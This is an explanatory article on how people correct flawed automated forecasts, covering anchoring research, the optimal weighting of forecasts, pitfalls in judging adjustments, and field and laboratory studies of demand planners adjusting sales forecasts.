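# How People Correct Flawed Automated Outputs: Under-Adjustment and Human Oversight

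## What it means to correct an automated output too little

Many organisations have a person check the output of a statistical model or an AI system before anyone acts on it. For example, a supermarket chain's forecasting program might predict that one store will sell 500 crates of bottled water next week. The planner knows about a street festival outside the store, which the program does not take into account, and would have guessed 700. The planner can keep the 500, replace it with 700 or choose a number in between. People in this position often move the number in the right direction but not far enough. They also make the opposite mistake of changing good forecasts so much that they become worse.

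The same situation arises with risk scores in child protection, X-ray readings and the actions of AI agents, so the terms defined here are general. An *output* is the number, score, label or action that a model or AI system proposes. The *reviewer* is the person who may accept, change or reject the output before it takes effect. The festival is an example of *private information*, a fact that is useful for prediction and that the reviewer knows but the model does not use. *Human oversight* is the wider arrangement in which a person can monitor, change or stop an automated system's decisions.

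Suppose that 660 crates is the best answer anyone could have given on the day, with the facts then available. The output of 500 needs a change of 160. The *share corrected* is the reviewer's change divided by the change that was needed:

share corrected = (final answer − output) / (best answer − output)

| Final answer | Reviewer's change | Share corrected | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | −40 | −0.25 | Wrong-direction adjustment |
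| 500 | 0 | 0 | No correction |
| 580 | +80 | 0.5 | Under-adjustment |
| 660 | +160 | 1 | Full correction |
| 740 | +240 | 1.5 | Over-adjustment |

Under-adjustment and over-adjustment can produce equally large errors. Planners who order 580 or 740 crates both miss by 80, which is still better than the program's miss of 160. Over-adjustment is worse than no review only when the share corrected exceeds 2, which here means an order above 820.

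The size of the remaining error matters as well as the share corrected. The share is undefined when the output was already right, and it exaggerates small mistakes when the output was nearly right. If the program proposed 500 crates and the best answer were 502, a planner who ordered 510 would have a share corrected of 5 but would be only eight crates out. A high share can also hide a large mistake. Suppose a software fault adds a zero and the program proposes 5,000 crates when about 700 would be right. That is an *extreme error*, an output so far from the best answer that acting on it would do serious harm or look absurd to an informed person. A planner who removes 90% of the error still orders about 430 crates too many.

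### Why people stop short

The usual explanation for under-adjustment is *anchoring*, in which a number people see first pulls their later estimates toward it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) demonstrated this by spinning a wheel of fortune and asking participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. Participants then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25% among those who started from 10 and 45% among those who started from 65. The wheel's number had nothing to do with the United Nations, so the 20-point difference came entirely from the starting number. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

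People can also adjust too little from a number they came up with themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 512 for students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 for those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards from there. The correct answer is 40,320, so both medians were far too low.

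Epley and Gilovich, in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, proposed that people adjust a value until it seems plausible, then stop. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) describe a loop in which people test the current figure, move further if it seems wrong, and test again until it is good enough. Since most people find a wide range of values plausible, they stop at the edge of that range nearest to where they began. For example, a planner who finds anything between 600 and 800 crates believable will stop at about 600 when starting from 500, and at about 800 when starting from 900.

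One explanation for under-adjustment is that considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it, though this explanation has since failed direct tests. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes another, that people are reluctant to make changes that look extreme.

The plausible-value account predicts that people in a hurry will stay closer to the anchor. Rastogi and colleagues built on this idea in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), treating extra time as a way to reduce the influence of an AI recommendation. But recent tests have given the prediction little support. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) ran four preregistered studies with a total of 898 people. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was half or double the true length. The high hints raised estimates by an average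 of 1,567 km. People with a time limit took about half as long to answer as those without one, but the hints did not affect them more. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

Earlier results on what strengthens or weakens anchoring also look shaky. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat Epley and Gilovich's work. One failed and the other had mixed results. Anchoring itself is well established, at least when people type in a number. In the studies by Röseler and colleagues, it weakened or vanished when people answered in other ways. Why it happens is much less settled, and it would be unwise to assume that a reviewer with more time will correct more.

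Stopping early may also be sensible. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) models estimation as a series of small steps, each of which takes time. The person chooses the number of steps that minimises the combined loss from time spent and expected remaining error, and that number turns out to be very small. As a made-up example, suppose each minute of thought halves the planner's distance from 660, and a minute of the planner's time is worth as much as 30 crates of error. The first minute cuts the gap from 160 to 80, and the second cuts it to 40. A third minute would remove only 20 more crates of error, less than the minute is worth, so the planner does well to stop at 620, with a share corrected of 0.75.

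Effort that is reasonable for everyday errors can still be far too little for a rare, huge one. If the gap were 1,600 crates, the same planner ought to keep adjusting for five minutes, leaving only 50. But in the model by Lieder and colleagues, people settle the number of steps in advance to suit the average case. A planner with a two-minute habit would therefore leave 400 crates of the error in the order.

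Two experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) give some direct evidence that people make this trade. Participants adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was higher, and more when the penalty for errors was higher. Röseler and colleagues object that the task differed so much from the usual ones that the effect may not be anchoring. Paying people for accuracy had no effect in the 1974 study, but experiments by Simmons and colleagues suggest that motivated people adjust further only if they know which direction to adjust in. The festival planner knows the direction, but a reviewer who only senses that an output is wrong may not.

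Anchoring mostly concerns numbers, but two other terms describe how people respond to automated systems in general. *Automation bias* is following an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong, as when the planner orders 500 crates with the festival poster in plain view. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting or discounting an algorithm, typically after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than people. An example is a planner who overrides the program every week because of one bad forecast in March.

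### How much a reviewer should change

Unlike a wheel of fortune, an automated output usually contains information, so staying close to it is partly right. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) questions whether this should be called a bias at all. Researchers often measure an output's influence by the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, which the study describes as moderate anchoring. The advice had more influence under time pressure, in contrast to the results with rivers. Judging whether 0.51 is too high requires a benchmark. It would be almost exactly right if the AI and the participants were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, but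 far too high if the AI was much worse.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, credits the benchmark to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 worked out how to weight two forecasts so that the error of the combination varies as little as possible. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, applies their method to nearly the planner's situation: a company has one sales forecast from a statistical model and another from its regional managers. Assume that neither source runs too high or too low on average, and that the errors of one have nothing to do with the errors of the other. Then:

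weight on own estimate = output's error variance / (output's error variance + own error variance)

Error variance is the square of the error's standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical error. Suppose the program typically misses by 100 crates in weeks like this one and the planner by 50. The weight on the planner's estimate is then 100² / (100² + 50²) = 10,000 / 12,500 = 0.8, and the best answer is 0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × 500 = 660 crates.

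The formula comes from minimizing the variance of the combined error. If the planner's estimate gets weight w, that variance is 2,500w² + 10,000(1 − w)², which is lowest when 2,500w = 10,000(1 − w), so w = 0.8. The combined estimate then has a typical error of about 45 crates, a little smaller than the planner's alone and much smaller than the program's.

This is why 700 was not the best answer, even though the planner knew about the festival. A planner who trusted the 700 completely would have a share corrected of 1.25, and one who split the difference and ordered 600 would have a share of 0.63. The right correction depends on whether the planner or the program is usually more accurate. If their typical errors were swapped, so that the program missed by 50 and the planner by 100, the weight on the planner's estimate would fall to 0.2 and the best answer to 540. An order of 660, which was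 exactly right before, would then be four times too large a correction, with a share corrected of 4.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the two errors are unrelated. If the planner and the program rely on the same sales records, they will tend to err in the same direction, and the formula needs an extra term for the correlation. With a correlation of 0.4, the weight on the planner's estimate rises from 0.8 to 0.94. At 0.5 it reaches 1, and the program's estimate adds nothing to the planner's.

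Anchoring can also distort the planner's estimate. A planner who sees the 500 before forming a view may estimate 640 instead of 700. Weighting that estimate at 0.8 and the output at 0.2 then gives 612, which counts the output twice, once in the planner's estimate and once in the formula. Reviewers can avoid this by writing down an estimate before they see the output.

Reviewers aren't given their error variances, but an analyst with a record of past weeks can estimate the weight by regressing the difference between actual sales and the output on the planner's disagreement with the output. This estimate is noisy. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues explain in *The forecast combination puzzle* why combinations with carefully estimated weights often do worse in practice than a plain average. But a plain average also does poorly when one forecast is much more accurate than the other. In the planner's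 example, it would have a typical error of 56 crates, worse than the planner alone. The benchmark is best read as a rough guide that can distinguish a weight of 0.2 from 0.8, but not 0.75 from 0.8.

People do not seem to instinctively follow anything like the laws of probability when they revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation. In an experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), models based on those laws missed the main patterns in the data. Simpler rules fit the data better, such as moving a fixed fraction of the way towards the recommendation, or not moving until some threshold is reached. According to the paper, telling people an AI system's overall accuracy may not be enough to make them use its advice well.

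Correcting by a fixed fraction is tolerable for ordinary errors but dangerous for extreme ones. If the planner applies the usual weight of 0.8 to the faulty output of 5,000 crates, the order is 1,560, more than twice what the store needs. The planner is wrongly treating the program's typical error as still 100. When a malfunction is suspected, the output could be wrong by almost any amount, so its error variance is enormous. With a typical error of 1,000, the weight on the planner's own estimate is 0.998. The *Combination of Forecasts* notes show more generally that as the error variance of one forecast grows without limit, the best weight on the other approaches 1. A reviewer who suspects a malfunction should therefore discard almost all of the output.

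The planner's estimate should get most of the weight even if it is not certain that the program has broken down in this way. If the chance is only one in ten, the program's average error variance is 109,000 instead of 10,000, and the weight on the planner's estimate is already 0.98. The size of the disagreement is also a strong reason to suspect a fault, since the two estimates should differ by roughly 110 crates when both sources are working normally, and here they differ by 4,300.

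### Why one shortfall proves nothing

So far, the best answer has meant the best one given what was known on the day, but people usually judge an order afterwards against what the store sold. Suppose the planner orders exactly 660 crates, the best answer on the day, and the store sells 720. Measured against sales, the share corrected is 160 / 220, or 0.73, and the planner seems to have corrected too little. If the store sells 610, the share is 1.45 and the planner seems to have corrected too much. The decision was ideal in both cases, and misses of 50 or 60 crates are normal when the typical error is 45.

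Over enough weeks these misses cancel out, unless someone selects weeks by their outcome. Managers tend to do this by asking questions when the shelves are empty by noon, and in those weeks the order was by definition too small.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how badly it can mislead to judge forecasts only on extreme outcomes. The paper simulates 10,000 outcomes, each made of a predictable part and a larger random part. A "perfect" forecast used the exact value of the predictable part. An "extremist" forecast always added 2.5 to that value, a huge exaggeration on this scale. Over all the outcomes, the perfect forecast had an average squared error of 0.67, against 6.96 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

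In their set-up, the share of error corrected can make even the best possible reviewer seem to correct too little. Suppose the output is 0 in every case, and a reviewer who knows the predictable part of each outcome moves the output all the way to it. Nobody could do better. Yet among the cases where the outcome was 3, the reviewer's answers average only 1, because luck accounts for much of most outcomes that high. An analyst who groups cases by outcome would therefore report that the reviewer corrected a third of the error.

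Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, makes the same point about groceries. Any item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so it looks over-forecast however good the forecasts were. Tichy's employer, Blue Yonder, sells forecasting software and has an interest in excusing forecasts that look wrong, but the argument is simple probability and doesn't depend on the company's products. The remedy is to group cases by what people predicted before averaging the outcomes.

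One way to check for under-adjustment is to collect the cases where reviewers raised the output by the same amount, say 100, and compare the outcomes with the original output. If the outcomes average 100 above the output, the changes were the right size. If they average 160 above it, the reviewers systematically under-adjusted, with a share corrected of about 0.63. If they average 40 above it, the changes were two and a half times as large as they should have been. It takes many cases to distinguish a systematic error from chance. For a planner with a typical error of 45 crates, a shortfall of 60 in one week could easily be chance. An average shortfall of 60 over 25 separate weeks almost certainly isn't, since chance alone would typically shift that average by only 9.

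Outputs that reviewers left unchanged need a slightly different test, because there is no change to group them by, and missed increases can cancel out missed cuts. The analyst has to group them by something the reviewer could have known beforehand. For example, if planners left the program's forecasts for festival weeks unchanged and sales averaged 150 crates above them, the planners should have raised those forecasts.

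## Demand planners adjusting sales forecasts in four companies

Much of the evidence on how planners correct forecasts at work comes from four companies in Britain: a pharmaceutical manufacturer, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) examines 66,068 of the companies' forecasts, covering 1,536 products. For each forecast, the researchers had the software's figure, the planners' final figure and actual sales, so they could check whether the planners' changes had helped. A journal version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, followed in 2009.

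All four companies worked in much the same way. At the start of each month or week, the software extrapolated a forecast for each product from past sales. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to compare the forecasts with what they knew about promotions, the weather, stock levels and customers, and to agree on final figures. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the pharmaceutical company held 17 of these meetings a month, which took up about 80 hours of managers' time.

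The manufacturers made monthly forecasts and changed between 61% and 92% of the software's figures. The retailer made weekly forecasts. Its four forecasters had more than 26,000 to handle each time, and they changed only 8% and 14% in the two product groups studied. The forecasters in all four companies said they aimed for accuracy and that senior managers did not alter their figures afterwards.

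### Too little, too much or the wrong way

Planners changed nearly 13,000 forecasts in total. Fildes and colleagues sorted the changes by comparing them with what the companies went on to sell:

| Planners' change | Too little | Too much | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 33.6% | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.5% | 25.2% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, raised | 17.0% | 32.4% | 50.6% |
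| Retailer, lowered | 46.3% | 33.2% | 20.5% |

Planners who lowered a forecast most often changed it too little. This pattern alone doesn't show anchoring, because planners who always chose the best possible forecast would produce it too. Suppose planners cut a forecast from 1,000 units to 800, and 800 is the best possible forecast, with sales equally likely to land above or below it. Half the time, sales come in below 800 and the cut looks too small. The other half is split between two apparent mistakes, cutting too much (sales between 800 and 1,000) and moving in the wrong direction (sales above 1,000).

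By this measure, the planners' cuts were about the right size, or very slightly too large. If the software's figure had kept them from cutting enough, well over 50% of the cuts would have been too small. Their increases were clearly too large. About two thirds of the forecasts that manufacturers raised were above actual sales, as were 83% of those the retailer raised.

The three outcomes also differ in how they affect forecast error. A change that is too small always improves the forecast. Manufacturers added an average of 44 percentage points to the error when they raised a forecast that they should have lowered, compared with 11 when they lowered one that they should have raised.

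### Accuracy before and after the meetings

Fildes and colleagues measured errors as a percentage of actual sales, so a forecast of 120 units when 100 sell has an error of 20%. They left the most extreme 2% of values out of their averages. In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for the software's forecast and the second is for the planners'. Typical bias is the median error, with errors above and below actual sales given opposite signs.

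| Planners' change | Average error | Median error | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 9.8% too low → 9.4% too high |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 14.0% too high → 2.2% too low |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | none → 39.2% too high |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 22.3% too high → 3.6% too low |

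The working paper defines the percentage error as forecast minus actual, but its bias figures only make sense as actual minus forecast. Under the stated definition, they would imply that upward adjustments lowered the forecasts. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013), which uses more data from one of the four companies, defines error as actual minus forecast.

Both groups improved the forecasts they lowered and removed nearly all of the typical bias. The manufacturers' increases are harder to judge because the median error fell slightly while the average rose by more than ten percentage points. A small number of very bad increases probably caused most of that rise, since extreme cases affect the average much more than the median. The 2009 version reported slightly better results for the planners. According to Davydenko and Fildes, it found no significant change in the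 average percentage error when planners raised forecasts. Its abstract reports that accuracy improved on average in three of the four companies.

Fildes and colleagues also estimated how large the planners' changes should have been, by regressing actual sales on the software's forecast and the planners' change. A weight of 1 on the change means it was the right size on average, and a weight of 0.5 means it should have been half as large. For manufacturers, the weight was 0.99 on cuts and 0.45 on increases. For the retailer, it was 0.62 on cuts and 0.27 on increases.

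When a manufacturer's planners raised a forecast from 1,000 units to 1,200, they should have raised it by only about 90. Their share corrected was therefore about 2.2, slightly above the point at which a correction does more harm than good. The retailer's share was about 3.7 for increases, far above that point, and about 1.6 for cuts, which were too large but still useful. The retailer's figures are rougher because the regression also lowered the software's forecasts.

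Much of the problem was that planners raised the wrong forecasts, as a third of the manufacturers' increases went in the wrong direction. A weight of 0.45 doesn't mean that planners exaggerated the effect of every promotion. The weight would have been about 0.5 if half of their increases had been exactly right and the other half unnecessary.

These weights suggest an easy remedy in which planners choose a change and the software automatically shrinks it. Fildes and colleagues tested this on later data that they had not used to estimate the weights. For the retailer's increases, the average error fell from 47.7% to 27.4%, slightly better than the 30.3% from the software alone. For the manufacturers' increases, it fell from 42.5% to 32.9%, slightly worse than the software's 32.3%. Shrinking therefore removed nearly all the error that planners had added, but on average it gained almost no accuracy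 from what they knew. Halving every change also improved the increases, but it made the manufacturers' cuts less accurate because those had already been the right size.

Automatically shrinking forecasters' adjustments may not work for long. Fildes and colleagues warn that forecasters may put in less effort if they know a formula will alter their figures, or may exaggerate their adjustments to compensate.

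### The largest errors

When planners at the manufacturers lowered forecasts, the average error fell by 20 percentage points but the median error fell by only 5, so much of the gain came from a minority of very bad forecasts. Fildes and colleagues conclude that planners reduced many extreme errors but did not eliminate them.

Planners also left other large errors uncorrected. The forecasts that manufacturers didn't adjust had a median error of 13.6% but an average error of 60.5%, so some of them must have been very wrong, mostly by being too high. Assuming that each product would sell as much as it had the month before would have given an average error of 37.5%. A warning whenever the software's forecast was far from the previous month's sales might have caught some of these errors.

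Planners also let through or created extreme errors in the forecasts they changed, 3.1% of which were off by more than 250%. The study did not count how many extreme errors planners caught, so their catch rate is unknown. It is also unclear how many of these errors were serious, since forecasting 40 units when 10 sell is a 300% error but may cost the company very little.

### A fairer way to measure the damage

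Another problem with percentage errors is that they make increases to a forecast look worse than they are. Increases tend to do the most harm when sales turn out low, and dividing by low sales inflates the error. Dividing by sales shrinks the error from the most harmful cuts, because these tend to happen when sales turn out high.

Davydenko and Fildes therefore proposed a different measure. For each product, they divided the planners' average error in units by the software's, so a ratio of 0.9 means the planners' errors were 10% smaller. They then combined the ratios using a geometric mean, in which halving the error on one product offsets doubling it on another. They applied this measure to 4,779 changed forecasts from the maker of household products. Overall, the planners' changes had raised the percentage error, with extremes trimmed, from 34.5% to 37.2%, but on the new measure they had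 reduced errors by 10%. Downward changes reduced errors by 29%, and upward changes reduced them by 4%.

On the fairer measure, the increases look nearly useless rather than harmful, at least in this company. Cuts still helped more often: planners improved 66% of the forecasts they lowered and 53% of those they raised. These counts don't depend on how the errors are scaled, and neither does the finding that most of the raised forecasts ended up above actual sales.

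Fildes and Goodwin's advice to be very wary of increasing forecasts rests partly on percentage errors, and one of their figures also exaggerates the case. They say that planners' changes at the three manufacturers reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, and that banning all increases would have made the reduction more than 20 points. But the 3.6 is an average over all the forecasts that planners changed, while the 20 covers only those they lowered. Across all the changed forecasts, the reduction under a ban would have been about 9 points.

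### Small changes and large ones

Large changes were more likely than small ones to go in the right direction. Fildes and colleagues split the changes at the median size for each company. Among manufacturers, 74% of the larger increases went the right way, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. For cuts, the figures were 79% and 63%. Only 36% of the retailer's smaller increases went the right way.

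Fildes and Goodwin argue that planners make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, and make small ones when they are unsure or out of habit. They suspected that some forecasters tweaked figures just to show that they were doing their job. A consultant also told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, and approve later ones with little scrutiny as they tire. This is an anecdote, but a company could easily test it by shuffling the order in which forecasts are reviewed.

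Although the 2009 abstract says that small changes often damaged accuracy, Fildes and colleagues found that cancelling the smallest half of the changes did not reliably improve the forecasts, and made the ones that planners had lowered worse. Many of the small cuts had been in the right direction but not large enough. The better argument for making fewer small changes is that they take up time planners could spend on the few forecasts where they know something important.

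Fildes and colleagues found that the larger the change planners made, the more the final forecast tended to overshoot. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they measured the size of a change as a percentage of actual sales. When sales are unexpectedly low, an ordinary change looks large and the forecast looks too high, so large changes and overshooting would appear together even if planners handled large and small changes equally well.

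### Why increases went wrong

Fildes and colleagues mainly blame optimism. Planners expect promotions and price cuts to succeed, and enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing encourage them. Planners are more realistic about bad news. The researchers also considered whether planners had judged a promotion's effect correctly but got its timing wrong. If so, a forecast increase that was wrong one month should have been right the next. But 43.3% of the manufacturers' increases that followed a wrong-direction adjustment were also in the wrong direction.

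The evidence for optimism is indirect, since nobody asked planners what they truly expected to sell. A planner who fears empty shelves more than full warehouses would also raise forecasts too far, even without being optimistic, and the pharmaceutical company did prefer to forecast on the high side. Planners also have more room to overdo increases than cuts, because a forecast cannot go below zero but has no upper limit.

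A simpler explanation for the retailer's results is that its forecasters were often entering stock targets rather than predicting sales. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. A stock target should be above actual sales most of the time, so it is wrong to count it as a failed correction. Fildes and Goodwin accept that their error measures were unfair to the retailer's forecasters. They still criticise the practice, because other managers could mistake a stock target for a sales forecast, and because the retailer had never worked out how often it was willing to run out of a product.

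Mixing the two can also lead a company to overstock in two ways. Companies commonly keep a reserve, called safety stock, and base its size on past forecast errors. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) explains that when forecasts are too high, the company first orders too much, then treats the forecast errors as a sign that demand is unpredictable and increases its reserve.

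Another cause was that planners found reasons for movements in sales that were probably random. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, if sales rise before a price increase, planners say that customers were stocking up. If sales do not rise, they say that high interest rates put customers off. Such explanations make people overconfident in their changes. In later work, Fildes and Goodwin mention that a large error in the previous forecast can also prompt changes, though the error may be just bad luck.

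Planners had little chance to learn from their past adjustments. Their screens did not clearly show past sales and errors. Three of the four systems let planners record the reason for a change, but planners did so so haphazardly that they could not explain old changes from their own notes. None of the companies reviewed why changes had gone in the wrong direction.

The software was also poor, and the planners made some of their changes to compensate. Nobody had tuned it properly, and at the retailer it was less accurate than assuming that each week's sales would equal the previous week's. These planners were correcting a much weaker system than the ones many companies now use.

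### Later evidence from companies

Later evidence supports the difference between increases and cuts. *Forecast value added in demand planning* pooled around 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of the products. Increases were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while cuts, particularly large ones, usually improved them.

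The pattern persists with better software. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million forecasts that an AI system made for a large European retailer in 2019, one for each product, store and day. Planners often made large increases to the forecasts, and these were often inaccurate. Large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate. On average, the planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy.

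Planners do respond to how good a system is. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer as it replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Users generally lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low, and they made smaller changes as the system improved. They reacted more strongly to poor forecasts when these came from AI. The researchers think this is because people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails. In two laboratory experiments, they found that the AI label made no difference on its own but strengthened people's reaction to poor performance. A company that switches to AI may therefore see larger corrections at first, when the system is making the most mistakes. It is unclear from the published summary whether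 those corrections are the right size.

How much people improve a forecast also depends on what they are forecasting. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) ran a field experiment on about 1,888 products that a consumer goods company sold through a large Chinese online retailer. They compared the AI system's own forecasts with forecasts in which people took part at some or all of the steps. People helped most with long-range forecasts under low uncertainty and least with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. People can most easily mistake noise for a pattern when demand is hard to predict, which is also when one might expect their judgment to be most useful.

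None of these studies shows whether the changes made money. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested this at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override the decisions of a data-driven planning tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining products. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) points out that growing products have little sales history, so the tool had less to learn from.

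A second experiment had the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, worked with a spare parts chain where 24 merchants managed 17,476 products. This time, the merchants could change the forecast that went into the stocking algorithm, and profitability rose 4.92% compared with full automation. Growing products are unlikely to explain the gain, since the researchers classed only 521 as growing.

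The difference may have arisen because merchants in the 2025 experiment supplied what they knew about demand and left the algorithm to work out how much stock to hold. Fildes and Goodwin had recommended this separation after watching the British retailer's forecasters try to do both jobs at once. But the two experiments used different tools at different times, and neither directly compared the two kinds of override.

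### Limits and automated reviewers

A company may not need a person to choose a new number when an algorithm makes an extreme error. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes pricing algorithms that ran with nobody checking them. One priced a textbook at $23 million. Another priced thousands of products at £0.01, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who saw these prices would have rejected them, but a simple price limit would also have blocked them.

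Chen and colleagues analysed limits of this kind mathematically. In their example, a petrol station manager refuses to charge more than $5.00 a gallon because a nearby station charges $4.80. If the algorithm recommends $5.10, the station charges $5.00, and it follows any recommendation below that. They prove that a fixed limit usually adds nothing if the algorithm keeps improving towards the best decision as it gathers data. A limit can help when the algorithm lacks important information such as competitors' prices, uses a wrong model of demand, or has corrupted data. A limit leaves ordinary forecasts unchanged, unlike the planners in the four companies. But it moves an extreme forecast only as far as the limit, so a generous limit can still leave a large error.

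Some researchers now want AI to adjust forecasts in place of planners. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent built on a language model that revises a forecast using a restricted set of actions, each of which needs supporting evidence. This would produce the record of reasons that the four companies lacked, but it would not necessarily prevent the mistakes. *JudgeCast* (2026) presents another automated system for adjusting forecasts. Its errors on one dataset resembled the planners' mistakes, as it sometimes moved forecasts in the wrong direction and sometimes changed forecasts that were already nearly right. When it made these unnecessary changes, similar past cases had supported an adjustment, and nothing known at the time showed that the new case would be different.

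## A laboratory test of forecasts that leave something out

Company records show what planners changed and what customers then bought, but not what the planners knew at the time. In a laboratory, researchers decide what each participant knows and can calculate the right correction in advance. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) reports three online experiments of this kind, in which people forecast demand with help from an algorithm.

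Their theory is that people form their own estimate, look at the algorithm's and settle on a point in between. The researchers call this *naive advice weighting*, because people give their own estimate nearly the same weight whether or not they know something important that the algorithm ignores. A planner who did this would move the forecast halfway towards their own estimate in the week of a street festival, and also in an ordinary week, when their estimate is little better than a guess. They would adjust the festival forecast too little and the ordinary one too much.

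In the first experiment, people predicted demand for 20 products with the algorithm's predictions in front of them. Each product had a public feature, which the algorithm used, and a private feature, which only the participant could take into account. Both affected demand:

expected demand = 131 + 1.6 × public feature + 0.75 × private feature

The algorithm left out the last term, so the best answer was always its forecast plus 0.75 times the private feature. Participants did not need to work out how much weight to give the public feature, because the algorithm had already weighted it correctly.

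### The same habit with two products

Suppose two products both have a public feature of 50, so the algorithm forecasts 131 + 80 = 211 units for each, but one has a private feature of 100 and the other 10. Suppose also that a participant's own estimates are always 16 units too low, and that the participant gives those estimates the same weight as the algorithm's forecast.

| | Private feature 100 | Private feature 10 |
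|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 211 | 211 |
| Best answer | 286 | 218.5 |
| Own estimate | 270 | 202.5 |
| Final answer | 240.5 | 206.75 |
| Share corrected | 0.39 | −0.57 |

With the high private feature, the participant has information worth 75 units but adds only 29.5 to the forecast. This under-adjustment leaves an error of 45.5 units. With the low private feature, the participant has almost no information that the algorithm lacks, but still adjusts the forecast in the wrong direction, increasing the error from 7.5 units to 11.75.

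The participant did the same thing both times, and a little algebra shows why the results were so different. The distance from the output to the participant's own estimate is the needed change plus the participant's own error. The participant moves a fixed fraction of that distance, so:

share corrected = weight on own estimate × (1 + own error / needed change)

For the product with the high private feature, the share corrected is 0.5 × (1 − 16/75) = 0.39. The participant's own error dominates the result when the needed change is small, but hardly matters when the change is very large, where the share corrected is close to the weight of 0.5.

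A constant weight therefore leaves much of an extreme error uncorrected, as it did with the faulty forecast of 5,000 crates. For example, if the private feature were 1,000, the best answer would be 961, but the final answer would be only 578.

### When the best answer lies outside both estimates

Averaging two estimates works well when one is too high and the other too low, because the errors partly cancel. In both of these examples, the two estimates are too low, so no average of 211 and 270 can reach 286, and no average of 211 and 202.5 can reach 218.5. A participant who averages would do best to use 270 for one product and 211 for the other, giving their own estimate full weight in the first case and none in the second.

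When a model omits something that only ever raises demand, its forecasts are always too low. If the participant's estimate is also too low, the best answer lies above both, and this will probably happen often. The usual formula for weighting two forecasts by their error variances assumes that neither is too high or too low on average, which isn't true of the algorithm's forecasts here.

To forecast above the higher of the two numbers, a participant has to stop treating them as competing estimates of the same quantity. The algorithm's 211 is a good estimate of demand without the private feature. The participant can supply the missing 75 units, which should be added to the algorithm's estimate.

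Averaging causes problems even when the participant's errors are as often too high as too low. Suppose these errors are typically 16 units. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of the final answer for different weights.

| Weight on own estimate | Private feature 100 | Private feature 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 7.5 |
| 0.18 | 62 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 8.8 |
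| 0.92 | 16 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 |

The best weight is about 0.96 for products with the high private feature and 0.18 for those with the low one. The best single weight for an even mixture of the two is about 0.92. This weight is nearly ideal for the high products, but on the low ones it produces about twice the error of accepting the algorithm's forecast.

The same arithmetic may help explain why the planners in the four companies chose the right direction less often for small changes than for large ones. If the participant's errors follow a bell curve, averaging moves the forecast in the right direction almost every time when the private feature is 100, but only about 68% of the time when it is 10, because the adjustment then mostly reflects the participant's error. The company data fit this explanation, but they also fit others, such as planners adjusting forecasts out of habit or to look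 busy.

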